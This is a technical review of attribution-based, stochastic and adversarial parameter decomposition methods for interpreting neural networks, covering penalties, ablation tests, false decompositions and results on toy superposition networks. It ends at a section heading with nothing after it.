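Braun and colleagues call their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each training input, they run the network once and compute every component's attribution from gradients, which takes one backward pass per output. They keep only the components with the $k$ largest attributions, add up their weights, and run the network again with the sum as its weights. Training adjusts the components until the second output matches the first.

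If $k$ is small, this works only when a few components are enough to produce the output. But the number of active components is no longer part of the loss. APD minimises the error for a value of $k$ that someone had to guess beforehand, and the best value is hard to find even when the correct decomposition is known.

The network that approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons shows the problem. Each function is needed on 1% of inputs, so an input needs one function on average. APD selects the largest attributions across a batch, so $k$ is the average number of components selected per input and can be fractional. Braun and colleagues set it to 1.28. This allows about 328 selections in a batch of 256 inputs, which almost never needs more. With the extra selections, APD spread some functions over several components, and running only the top component gave a large error for those functions. Setting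 $k$ to 1 reduced this, but more components contained two complete functions, since about half of all batches needed more than 256 selections.

The attributions can also be wrong. When an attention layer puts nearly all its weight on one token, its gradients are close to zero, even if removing a component would change the output a lot. An exact test would need a separate run for every combination of removed components. Braun and colleagues also tried penalising a power of the attributions instead of fixing $k$, but this worked less well, and they didn't identify why.

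For rank, APD uses the singular values $\lambda_m$ of each component's matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values that aren't zero, and the Schatten norm replaces this with

$$\sum_m |\lambda_m|^p, \qquad 0 < p \le 1$$

As $p$ approaches zero, every nonzero singular value contributes 1 and the sum approaches the rank. At larger $p$ the match is loose. Compare a rank-one matrix whose singular value is 1 with a rank-two matrix whose singular values are both 0.5. At $p = 0.5$ the sums are 1 and 1.41, and at $p = 1$ they are equal. (Computing singular values at every training step would be slow, so APD stores each matrix as a sum of products of two vectors and uses the vectors' lengths instead.)

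Halving every entry of a matrix lowers this sum without changing the matrix's rank, so the penalty also favours components that are too small. This may be why APD's components for two small superposition networks were only about 0.9 times their true length.

### Rank-one pieces with learned importances

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removes rank from the loss by splitting each weight matrix into subcomponents whose rank is fixed at one. The total rank in use then equals the number of subcomponents in use, so that number is the only quantity left to minimise.

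An earlier result suggested that fixing the rank would help. When Braun and colleagues restricted APD's components to rank one in each layer, in a two-layer version of the 100-function network, both of the failures described above nearly disappeared. Fixing the rank also saves memory, because each APD component is as large as the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues later used 38,912 subcomponents for their small language model. These take about 121 million numbers to store as rank-one matrices, but would take about 1.1 trillion if each were the size of an APD component.

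SPD also drops the attributions and the choice of $k$. Instead, it assigns each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 on each input. A value of 0 means that we can ablate the subcomponent, fully or partly, without changing the output, and 1 means that it has to stay whole. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a factor between $g$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output.

Measuring every importance directly would take far too many runs, so a second network learns to predict the importances. In SPD, each subcomponent has its own tiny network, whose only input is the amount the subcomponent reads from the activation. This is enough for the toy models but not for text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If both instances of "bank" have the same activation, they get the same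 importance, although the second probably matters more for "manager". The paper therefore adds a small attention layer that lets the prediction for one token depend on the others.

In adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method Bushnaq and colleagues used on their language model, one eight-layer transformer reads the activations entering all 24 weight matrices and predicts all 38,912 importances for each token. It uses later tokens as well as earlier ones, which makes sense because a word's information may only be needed later in the text. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. The description length leaves out these parameters, as it does an SAE's encoder, because the receiver only needs to be told which subcomponents are important and doesn't need to repeat the search.

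### Penalising importance

To make as few subcomponents important as possible, both SPD and VPD add a penalty for each input:

$$\sum_c |g_c|^p$$

The exponent determines how closely this follows a true count.

| Causal importance | Penalty at $p = 2$ | Penalty at $p = 1$ | Penalty at $p = 0.4$ | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1 |
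| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $p = 2$, the loss puts almost no pressure on small importances to reach exactly zero, but training is much easier. VPD therefore starts at $p = 2$ and lowers $p$ steadily to 0.4 over the whole run.

Exponents above 1 work here, although they wouldn't for an SAE. At $p = 2$, an SAE could halve the penalty by replacing a latent of value 1 with two copies of value 0.5. But if we split a needed subcomponent in two, the output still depends on both halves, so each half has an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles.

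The original rule is to fix the accuracy and then find the shortest description. SPD and VPD add the penalty to the reconstruction error, so the accuracy depends on the penalty's coefficient. In VPD, a fully important subcomponent adds 0.0002 to the loss on each token, not counting a further penalty on frequent use. An increase of 0.0002 in both reconstruction errors, one under random ablations and one under adversarial ablations, would raise the loss by the same amount. Bushnaq and colleagues found the penalty coefficient to be one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the output poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

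Small details of the smooth substitute can also change the result. The importances must be able to reach exactly 0 and 1, so the output of the network that predicts them is clamped to that range. A clamped value has no gradient, so a subcomponent at 0 might never recover. SPD avoided this by letting the values fall slightly below 0. With a high penalty coefficient, it split the output matrix of the 100-function network into about 100 pieces, although the matrix looks like a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this splitting, which resembled feature splitting in SAEs, to the negative values. It largely disappeared once they kept the values at 0 and let only the gradient pass through the clamp.

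A more basic limit is that the penalty depends only on when the subcomponents are used. If two circuits in the same layer are used on every token, separating them doesn't lower the penalty. A reader of the VPD announcement worried about this because the circuits that matter most for safety, such as any that drive deception, might be active very often. The developers agreed that the method would have trouble with several circuits that are all used on every token. Separating circuits that are used on somewhat fewer tokens should lower the loss in theory, but the developers didn't know whether their current training would separate circuits that are nearly always active.

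### How 64 circuits fit into eight rank-one pieces

Fixing the rank at one doesn't make every subcomponent simple. For example, in the 64-circuit construction from Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025), the idealised loss is lower for eight mixed pieces than for 64 separate ones.

Gibson divides each layer into blocks of neurons. Every input specifies a pair of blocks, $i$ and $j$, and starts in block $i$. A large negative bias switches off every block in the next layer except $j$, so the data can only pass from $i$ to $j$. The following layer sends the data back to $i$, and so on. The weights between each pair of blocks can be chosen freely, so every pair is a separate circuit, and eight blocks give $8 \times 8 = 64$ circuits.

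In the simplest case, each block is a single neuron, so the weights from one layer to the next form an 8-by-8 grid and each circuit uses one entry. The eight circuits that start at neuron $i$ fill one column, so their sum has rank one, and eight subcomponents can hold all 64 circuits.

The importance penalty is the same for both decompositions, because exactly one circuit runs on each input and so exactly one subcomponent is important, whether there are 64 separate ones or eight sums. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed mixed subcomponents in their own decompositions. What each one did seemed to depend on whether the activation pointed along its reading direction or the opposite way.

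VPD therefore adds a penalty on frequent use. If $s_c$ is the number of tokens in a batch on which subcomponent $c$ is important, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, the two penalties together are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c\,\big[1 + \beta \log_2(1 + s_c)\big]$$

with $\beta = 0.5$. (During training, $s_c$ is a sum of $|g_c|^p$ instead of a true count.) The 1 in the square brackets is the importance penalty and the logarithm is the new part. One subcomponent that is important on half of all tokens now gets a larger penalty than two that are each important on a quarter.

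VPD's batches contain 32,768 tokens. If the 64 circuits were equally common, each would run on 512 tokens and each of the eight sums would be important on 4,096. The penalty per token would be $1 + 0.5 \times 9 = 5.5$ for the separate circuits and $1 + 0.5 \times 12 = 7$ for the sums, so training would now favour splitting the sums into separate circuits.

The frequency part can outweigh the plain count. A subcomponent that is important on one token in a thousand adds about 3.5 per use, and one that is important on every token adds 8.5. Because $s_c$ is a number of uses, not a share of tokens, doubling the batch size adds about 0.5 to the penalty for each use, which slightly increases the pressure towards sparsity.

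### Does the frequency penalty follow from counting bits?

An efficient code for addresses would do the opposite, giving frequently used subcomponents shorter addresses so that each use takes fewer bits. Bushnaq and colleagues instead derive their penalty from the precision of the weights.

Suppose we store each number in a subcomponent with $b$ bits. Rounding then shifts the subcomponent by a distance of about $\delta = a_1 2^{-b}$, which halves with each extra bit. On every token where the subcomponent is important, the shift increases the error in the output by about $a_2 \delta^n$, for some whole number $n$. If the subcomponent is important on $s$ tokens, and we want the total added error to stay below $\varepsilon$, we need

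$$s\,a_2\,(a_1 2^{-b})^n < \varepsilon$$

Solving for $b$ gives

$$b > \frac{1}{n}\log_2 s + \text{constant}$$

So the required precision grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. Error measures that are zero when two outputs match usually grow with the square of a small shift, which would make $n = 2$. A subcomponent used four times as often then needs one more bit per number, and one used a thousand times as often needs about five more. If we count these bits each time the subcomponent is used, the total contains a term proportional to $s \log_2 s$, which is roughly the form of the penalty.

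The derivation makes several assumptions:

- Importances are either 0 or 1, and a small shift does nothing at all on tokens where the importance is 0.
- The same shift does the same damage for every subcomponent and on every token where it is important.
- The rounding is fine enough that a single power of $\delta$ describes the damage.
- Every subcomponent has the same error allowance, and we can treat the subcomponents one at a time.

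The second assumption looks the least realistic, since some subcomponents presumably decide the next word while others only adjust its probability.

The derivation also combines two incompatible assumptions about how the weights are sent. It takes the precision from a case where the sender stores one copy of the subcomponent for the whole dataset, since only then does the precision depend on the total number of uses. But the bits for that copy should then count once, not once per use. In the 64-circuit example, the part of the precision that depends on use would be proportional to $8 \times 12 = 96$ for the eight sums and $64 \times 9 = 576$ for the separate circuits, so the criterion would favor the sums. The derivation takes the counting from a case where the sender transmits the weights afresh for each input. In that case the bits should count at every use, but the precision needed for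 one input doesn't depend on how often the subcomponent is used on others.

Bushnaq and colleagues rely little on the derivation to justify the penalty. They say that its form was "largely motivated by empirical iteration" and that they aren't confident it is the best choice. They found that too small a coefficient tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. This is a practical reason to keep the penalty, but the penalty's value shouldn't be read as a number of bits.

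### Grouping subcomponents into components

Fixing every piece at rank one doesn't determine which pieces belong to the same mechanism. SPD left this step implicit because the right groups were obvious in its toy models. VPD groups the pieces with an explicit procedure, which comes much closer to the idealised loss because it doesn't need gradients.

The procedure treats a subcomponent as used on a token if its importance is above 0.01, and a group as used if any of its members is. With $k$ groups, of which group $i$ has $r_i$ members and is used on $s_i$ tokens, the cost has the same form as the idealised loss:

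$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i)$$

Every subcomponent starts in its own group, and the procedure merges two groups at a time. For 9,972 subcomponents, there are about 50 million possible first merges. Always choosing the merge that gives the shortest description length could lead to a poor grouping later, so the procedure ranks the pairs by description length and picks one at random, strongly favoring the shortest. The top-ranked pair has an 18% chance of being picked, and the top five together have a 63% chance. Merging continues until one group is left, and Bushnaq and colleagues then go back to the point where further merges stopped reducing the description length.

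To see what a single merge does, take 100,000 tokens that use 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents on average, and set $\alpha$ to 60, which corresponds to merging at about 90% overlap. Suppose two subcomponents are each used on 1,000 tokens, including 950 that use both. Separately, they cost

$$2{,}000 \times (13.28 + 60) \approx 146{,}600$$

The merged group is used on 1,050 tokens and has two members, so it costs

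$$1{,}050 \times (13.28 + 120) \approx 139{,}900$$

Merging therefore saves about 6,600 bits. It also reduces the number of groups by one, which shortens each of the 20.5 million other addresses by about 0.00014 bits and saves about 3,000 more bits in total.

| Tokens using each subcomponent | Tokens using both | Change in cost for the pair | Change for all other addresses | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
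| 1,000 | 950 | −6,600 | −3,000 | −9,600 |
| 1,000 | 800 | +13,400 | −3,000 | +10,400 |
| 20 | 0 | +2,400 | −3,000 | −600 |

(Bushnaq and colleagues define the overlap in their merge formula as the number of tokens that use both groups. The formula works only if it is the number that use at least one, as here. Otherwise every merge would lower the cost.)

The last row shows a weakness, because merging the two subcomponents lowers the description length even though they are never used together. They are used so rarely that shortening the other groups' addresses saves more bits than the larger group adds. At this value of $\alpha$, the same is true of any two subcomponents used on fewer than about 25 tokens in 100,000. This happens because every group's address has the same length, which is also why the simple sparse-list formula for SAEs favored adding merged latents too often.

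A larger $\alpha$ makes such merges less likely, but it also raises the overlap needed for all other merges. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully. They found most subcomponents easy to interpret on their own and rarely used the groups in their analyses, so the procedure has had little testing.

VPD's procedure also counts two subcomponents as used together only when both are important at the same token, although attention connects different tokens. Christensen and Smith decomposed a small transformer that had learned to find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat whatever came after it. In the second layer, the query subcomponent, which determines what to look for, was important only at the final token. The key subcomponent, which the query has to match, was important only at the token to be copied. Each needs the other to work, but VPD's procedure would count them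 as never used together.

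## What stops a short description from being false to the network?

The penalties on importance favor any decomposition that needs few pieces per input, even if the pieces are unrelated to how the network computes its output. Requiring the pieces to sum to the network's weights doesn't rule out false decompositions, because one extra piece can always supply the difference between the sum of the others and the weights.

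### Two false decompositions

Take a network with weights $\theta^*$ that can do many tasks, and train a separate expert network of the same shape for each task, without ever looking at $\theta^*$. Braun and colleagues suppose that the experts' weights are the components $P_1, \dots, P_{C-1}$, and define one more component as whatever is left over:

$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c$$

The components now sum exactly to the network's weights. For each input, one expert is enough to produce the right output, so the list of active components has a single entry. But the experts may compute their outputs by methods that the original network never uses.

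Bushnaq and colleagues take the idea further by making up, for every input $x$ in the dataset, a low-rank component $\theta_x$ that gives the original output on $x$ and is marked as needed only on $x$. A leftover component, never marked as needed, again corrects the sum. This is a lookup table in weight space, the counterpart of an SAE dictionary with one row per activation. Someone could build it from the network's outputs alone, and it would give no information about new inputs.

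Such a table scores very well on brevity. In a transformer, each $\theta_x$ needs two rank-one matrices, both in the last layer. One turns on some neurons, and the other uses those neurons to write whatever vector the output still lacks. With a billion tokens, an address takes 30 bits, so at $\alpha = 60$ the idealised loss is $30 + 2 \times 60 = 150$ per token. By the same formula, the 205 subcomponents an average token needs in the VPD decomposition give a loss of about 15,000. The false description is about a hundred times shorter and reproduces the outputs exactly.

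Training can exploit the same weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues report that, in practice, getting almost perfect outputs from the needed subcomponents alone is trivial if that goal is added to the training loss. They don't count this as progress, because the decomposition may not capture any more of the network's computation.

### Removing the unneeded pieces in any combination

Both false decompositions pass a weak test, which is to remove every unneeded piece at once and see whether the output stays the same. Braun and colleagues, and later Bushnaq and colleagues, require the output to stay the same when we remove any selection of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly. If a piece plays no part on some input, it shouldn't matter whether it is present, absent or at half strength.

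To state this exactly, let $g_c$ be the causal importance of subcomponent $c$ on input $x$. Choose any number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, and multiply the subcomponent by the mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

As $r_c$ varies, the mask covers the range from $g_c$ to 1 that SPD and VPD use in training. If $W'(r)$ stands for the masked weights, the condition is

$$f(x \mid W'(r)) \approx f(x \mid W) \quad \text{for every } r$$

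Setting every $r_c$ to 1 restores the full weights. Setting every $r_c$ to 0 leaves only what the importances protect. The weak test checks only the all-zero setting.

A two-dimensional example shows what the other points add. Suppose a layer copies its input unchanged, so $W$ is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and the inputs lie in only six directions, at 0, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees. Two rank-one subcomponents make up the identity, and most inputs need both. A false decomposition has six subcomponents, each copying one direction, so every input needs just one. The six sum to three times the identity, so a leftover of minus two times the identity corrects the total.

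When the input is a vector at 0 degrees, the matching piece alone gives the right output, and so do all six pieces with the leftover. If we remove only the leftover, the output is three times the correct length. If we also remove the pieces at 90, 120 and 150 degrees, the output is 2.2 times the correct length and points 23 degrees off. The other pieces therefore can't all count as unneeded, so the false decomposition loses its advantage. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar case to argue that parameter decomposition shouldn't suffer from feature splitting.

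Mixed selections and partial removal catch different faults. In a linear layer like this one, scaling all the unneeded pieces down together doesn't change the output, so only a mixed selection exposes the problem. In a nonlinear network, scaling them all to one half gives weights midway between an expert's and the original's. Even if two unrelated networks give the same output on an input, a network with weights midway between theirs usually won't, so partial removal can expose the fault.

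The condition also changes which pieces count as needed. Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5, so both are needed. Including both makes the description longer, but the network does run both.

### Sampling and searching the combinations

No one can check every combination of removals. On an input that needs 205 of 9,972 subcomponents, there are $2^{9767}$ ways to choose which of the others to remove, even if each is either kept whole or removed entirely.

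APD runs the network with only the $k$ selected components, which is the weak test, and relies on gradient attributions to choose them well. This works in the six-direction example. For the vector at 0 degrees, the matching piece has an attribution of 1, the other pieces have between 0 and 0.87, and the leftover has 2 (up to a common factor). APD would select the leftover first and get the wrong output, so training would move away from this decomposition. But the gradient is exact here only because the layer is linear, and it measures each component's effect with all the others at full strength.

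SPD performs the removals instead of estimating their effects. At each training step it draws every $r_c$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and penalises any change in the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found one draw per step sufficient, since training takes many steps and any combination could come up. In the six-direction example, a random draw typically leaves an error about 0.7 times as long as the correct output, so the false decomposition would incur a large penalty almost immediately. VPD also varies how many of the 24 weight matrices it masks at a time, so some runs test one masked matrix inside the original network and others test many together.

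Random draws mostly test typical combinations, but the condition also covers the worst ones. When thousands of pieces each have a small effect, the effects of a random selection tend to cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues found that in decompositions trained only on random masks, some combinations damaged the output much more than random ones did.

VPD therefore searches for combinations of $r_c$ values that produce a large output error. It computes how the error changes with each $r_c$, moves every $r_c$ in the direction that increases the error, keeps the values between 0 and 1, and repeats. Starting this search over at every training step would be slow, so VPD carries the values over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per step. It gives equal weight to the error from random masks and the error from the adversarial masks found by this search, because random masks help training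 get started and keep it from focusing only on worst cases. In a comparison run without the adversarial error, the masked network predicted text less well, especially when the masks removed most of the unneeded material.

VPD also has a leftover component for each matrix, equal to the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. But it fixes the leftover's importance at zero, so the search can remove it at any time. Removing it would break both false decompositions, because they need the leftover to cancel the other unneeded pieces.

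Removing the leftover from some matrices but not others also tests whether the learned pieces fit the original network. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) gives the example of the query and key matrices in attention. If both learned versions drifted by the same rotation, they would still match each other, but a learned query would no longer match an original key. Vigouroux and Sharkey still saw signs of some drift in these matrices.

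### Combining explanations of single inputs

Suppose a set of components $S_1$ explains the output on input $x_1$, and a set $S_2$ explains the output on $x_2$. Can we put the two explanations together? The combined set contains everything that $x_1$ needs, plus some components that it doesn't need. Keeping those extra components while removing the rest is one of the combinations that the condition covers, so the output on $x_1$ should barely change:

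$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big)$$

The same holds for $x_2$. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up in this way from single inputs to narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole network. False decompositions don't combine in this way. In the six-direction example, the pieces for 0 and 30 degrees are each exact on their own inputs, but together they turn a vector at 0 degrees into one that is 1.8 times as long as it should be and 14 degrees off.

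The condition guarantees that the needed pieces are enough to produce the output, but not that they include everything the network uses. If two mechanisms do the same job and either would suffice, we can mark only one as needed, and every permitted combination still gives the right output. The importance penalty rewards leaving the other out.

Vigouroux and Sharkey demonstrated this on a small transformer trained to copy a number. During training they randomly switched off one or the other of its two attention layers, so each layer learned to do the copying alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents involved. They detected the omissions by removing a subcomponent from both the full network and the reduced network, which keeps only the needed pieces. If the removal does much more harm in the reduced network, the full network probably contains a backup that the reduced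 one lacks. The check works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, but it also gave preliminary signs of missing backups when they decomposed a language model's handling of CSS, the code that styles web pages. Anyone who wanted to erase a fact from a network would need to find every copy of it.

### Two tests on a language model

If the any-combination condition prevents splitting, allowing more subcomponents shouldn't lead VPD to use more of them. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their four-layer language model four times, with between half and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main run. In each run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, although the number available rose eightfold. (The figure of 9,972 for the main run uses a different cut-off.) Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same.

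This was compared with two kinds of transcoder, one whose latents each write to a single layer and one whose latents can each write to several. When the dictionary size was raised from about 4,000 to 32,000, the number of latents in use rose roughly in proportion, with nearly all in use at both sizes.

This is good evidence against runaway splitting, especially because VPD's frequency penalty rewards breaking up common subcomponents. But Bushnaq and colleagues didn't repeat the four runs without the random and adversarial masks, so the experiment doesn't show that the condition is what prevented runaway splitting.

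A second comparison is less convincing. It measures the percentage of latents or subcomponents in a smaller decomposition that have more than one close match in a larger one, where a close match means that the output directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5. The percentage was 57% for the single-layer transcoders and only 2.7% for VPD. But even between VPD runs of the same capacity with different random seeds, the best match for an output direction had an average similarity of just 0.48. Many subcomponents may have had no close match at all, which would keep VPD's percentage low whether or not any of them had split.

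The other test measures how far the masked network's predictions can diverge from the original's when the search runs longer. Bushnaq and colleagues used 128 passages of 512 tokens and started from new masks instead of the ones kept during training.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

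A nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the masked network therefore diverges much more than this uniform model would, even though the search has changed only the parts of the weights that the decomposition marks as unneeded. Under random masks, the prediction loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.84.

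Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this decomposition fails the strict condition, and they aren't sure the decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to combine. The search method is fairly primitive, so a better one might find equally damaging combinations in fewer steps.

### How much robustness should one demand?

Full robustness is probably the wrong goal, because it would rule out decompositions that most people would accept. When a network runs more circuits than it has neurons, the circuits interfere slightly with one another. In the construction described in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, an essay on how such networks could work, the main source of error is signal that leaks from the active circuits into the inactive ones and returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer.

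Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each shift a word's score by 0.001, up or down at random. With all of them present, the shifts mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.1. But a search that chooses masks for this one input can remove every circuit that pushes the score up and keep every circuit that pushes it down, which lowers the score by about 5. To pass the strict test, the decomposition would have to mark thousands of these circuits as needed, and the description would no longer be short.

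Something similar may happen with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause of them, perhaps the main one. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the network was. The attacker alters the input and VPD's search alters the weights, but in both cases many small interferences can add up.

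Bushnaq and colleagues deal with the problem by making the search use the same $r_c$ for a whole batch when they evaluate a decomposition. (In training, each position in the batch has its own values, but the text at that position changes at every step, so the values can't be tuned to one input for long.) If the shifts in the example above are independent from token to token, a single choice of masks for all 65,536 tokens in the batch could change the score by at most about 0.14 on a typical token, instead of 5. Faults that recur across many inputs would still show up.

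The divergences in the table come from shared masks of this kind, so independent noise is unlikely to explain a value of 40. Real interference may be correlated across similar texts, and errors can grow from layer to layer. Still, some of the failure probably comes from systematic faults in the decomposition, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that substantially more robustness is possible.

VPD's test is also stricter than necessary because it masks rank-one subcomponents separately, even if they belong to one larger mechanism. Two halves of a mechanism might cancel on an input that doesn't use it, in which case removing both is harmless but removing only one is not. Grouping the subcomponents before training ends would avoid this, but VPD groups them only afterwards.

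Bushnaq and colleagues suggest deciding how much robustness to demand by asking which removals someone would actually perform, and on which inputs. Suppose we want to erase some of a model's knowledge of biology, without changing its behaviour on other subjects, by removing subcomponents it needs only for biology. Our choice of subcomponents is very unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated sentence, and if it did, the model would misbehave on that sentence and few others. A fault that changed the output on thousands of unrelated sentences would matter much more.

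Faithfulness then becomes a tolerance, much like the reconstruction error that someone has to fix before comparing SAEs by their bits. We look for the shortest description that satisfies

$$\max_{r \in R}\; D\big(f(x \mid W),\, f(x \mid W'(r))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. But here we have to choose the set $R$ of permitted removals as well as the size of the error $\varepsilon$. If $R$ contains only the removal of everything unneeded, the lookup table wins. If it contains every combination, chosen separately for each input, circuits in superposition fail. Between these extremes, a larger $R$ or a smaller $\varepsilon$ can only make the shortest description longer or leave it unchanged. The count of 205 subcomponents per token comes from a decomposition that diverges by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search. Keeping the divergence that low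 for 320 steps might well take more subcomponents per token, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't report how many.

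## What have networks decomposed this way shown?

Researchers first tested these methods on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew, so that they could check the decompositions against those mechanisms. They can't do this for Bushnaq and colleagues' language model, which needs 205 subcomponents for an average token, because nobody knows its true mechanisms.

### Recovering the pentagon

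Braun and colleagues applied APD to the pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, and to a larger version that stores 40 features in ten. The correct decomposition has one component for each column of $W$.

To score the result, they matched each column of $W$ with the component closest to it in direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.998 in the small network and 0.996 in the large one, so the directions were off by about four or five degrees. The components' lengths were less accurate, at 0.893 and 0.935 times those of the true columns.

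The components still summed to $W$, so the missing part of each column must have been in other components. APD's shrinkage is therefore also a mild form of mixing, in which each component contains traces of other features' mechanisms. Braun and colleagues suspect that these traces serve to reproduce the interference between features.

The small network was also hard to decompose. APD worked on it only with attributions computed from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that didn't help in other cases.

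### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The 100-function network takes 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and should output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to a 1,000-dimensional vector. The 50 neurons take this vector as input and add their results to it, and the transpose of the matrix maps the sum back to 100 outputs.

The trained network uses several neurons per function and does better than it would with one per function. Braun and colleagues expected APD to find one component per function. They allowed 130 components because some die during training.

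A neuron's contribution to function $i$ is the strength with which it reads input $i$ multiplied by the strength with which it affects output $i$. For each of the 100 functions, APD found a component whose neuron contributions had much the same pattern as the original network's, though they were again somewhat too small.

They then ran the network many times with a random half of the components removed. The error usually rose only a little when they spared the components for the active inputs, and it rose a lot when they removed those components too. But some components carried part of a second function, and removing one of these caused a large error whenever that function's input was active.

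In another version, Braun and colleagues put 25 neurons in each of two layers. APD found components that spanned both layers. A method that treats each layer separately would have to assemble such components afterwards. However, more of APD's components contained two functions in this version.

### Does this network compute in superposition?

Braun and colleagues suspected that their network might not depend on sparse inputs in the way that theories of computation in superposition predict, so they called what it does "compressed computation" instead. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) supported their suspicion in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which traced the network's low error to a side effect of the random matrix.

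Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite perpendicular. When the network reads its inputs back out of the wide vector, each output therefore picks up a few percent of every other active input. To get the right outputs, the neurons have to produce

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the "mixing matrix" $M$ cancels these unwanted contributions. One might expect the extra term to make the task harder, but it gives the network an easier way to reduce its error than computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

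Bhagat and colleagues varied the size of $M$. The network's advantage over a network that computes 50 functions and ignores the rest grew with $M$, at least up to a point, and disappeared when they removed $M$. The directions the neurons had learned lay mostly in the part of the space where $M$ has its 50 largest eigenvalues. A network built from $M$ alone, with no training on the task, showed a similar pattern of errors, although it didn't fully match the trained one. (Stefan Heimersheim, who supervised this work, was also one of APD's developers.)

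The APD result still holds for the trained weights, which contain 100 pieces that one can mostly remove when their inputs are off. But the experiment doesn't show that APD can separate more nonlinear computations than a layer has neurons, because this network probably doesn't perform that many. The expected answer of one mechanism per function was also a guess, since nobody had reverse-engineered the network.

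*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) gets a better test from a small change to the training. Its network has no connection carrying the inputs past the neurons, so $M$ is zero. The network learned only half of the 100 functions when trained on squared error, but learned all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily. Under the fourth-power loss, ignoring half of the functions gives a loss 28 times higher than learning them all. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution as the fourth power.

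Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of how this network operates. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. The output weights identify the input from its set of neurons. When they moved one input's neuron values onto another input's set, the largest output was always the second input's. Given the sets, a network described by three numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss.

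A correct decomposition of the input weights should presumably have 100 rank-one pieces, each writing mainly to one of these sets. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intend to test APD and SPD on the network but haven't published results.

### SPD on the same networks

SPD corrected the lengths. It penalizes the importances, not the size of the weights, so making a subcomponent too small does not reduce the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the two superposition experiments and added a harder version of each, with an identity matrix between the network's two steps.

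| Network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

(Direction is average cosine similarity to the true columns of $W$, and length is relative to theirs.)

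An identity matrix can test whether a method splits mechanisms into too many pieces. A two-dimensional identity matrix should decompose into two rank-one subcomponents that are almost always active. Given 20 subcomponents, SPD used two and left the rest close to zero. It used ten for the ten-dimensional identity. APD failed to find the right mechanisms.

On the 100-function network, SPD found 100 subcomponents in the input weights, one per function. APD had divided the output weights into about 100 components, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that are active together and seem to form a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's result was wrong, probably because of a badly chosen $k$, though they acknowledge that they were originally unsure which result was right. Their reasons for preferring SPD's result are sensible, including its cleaner match to the original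 network, but they based the choice partly on the output of the method they were testing.

SPD also decomposed a network that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons spread over three layers. APD had worked poorly on networks with more than two layers. The doubt about superposition presumably applies to the multi-layer networks too, because they use the same random matrix and residual connection.

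SPD needs less tuning than APD, but its results still depend on the coefficient of the importance penalty. When the coefficient was too large, even the needed subcomponents had importances well below 1.

### Induction heads and two facts in GPT-2

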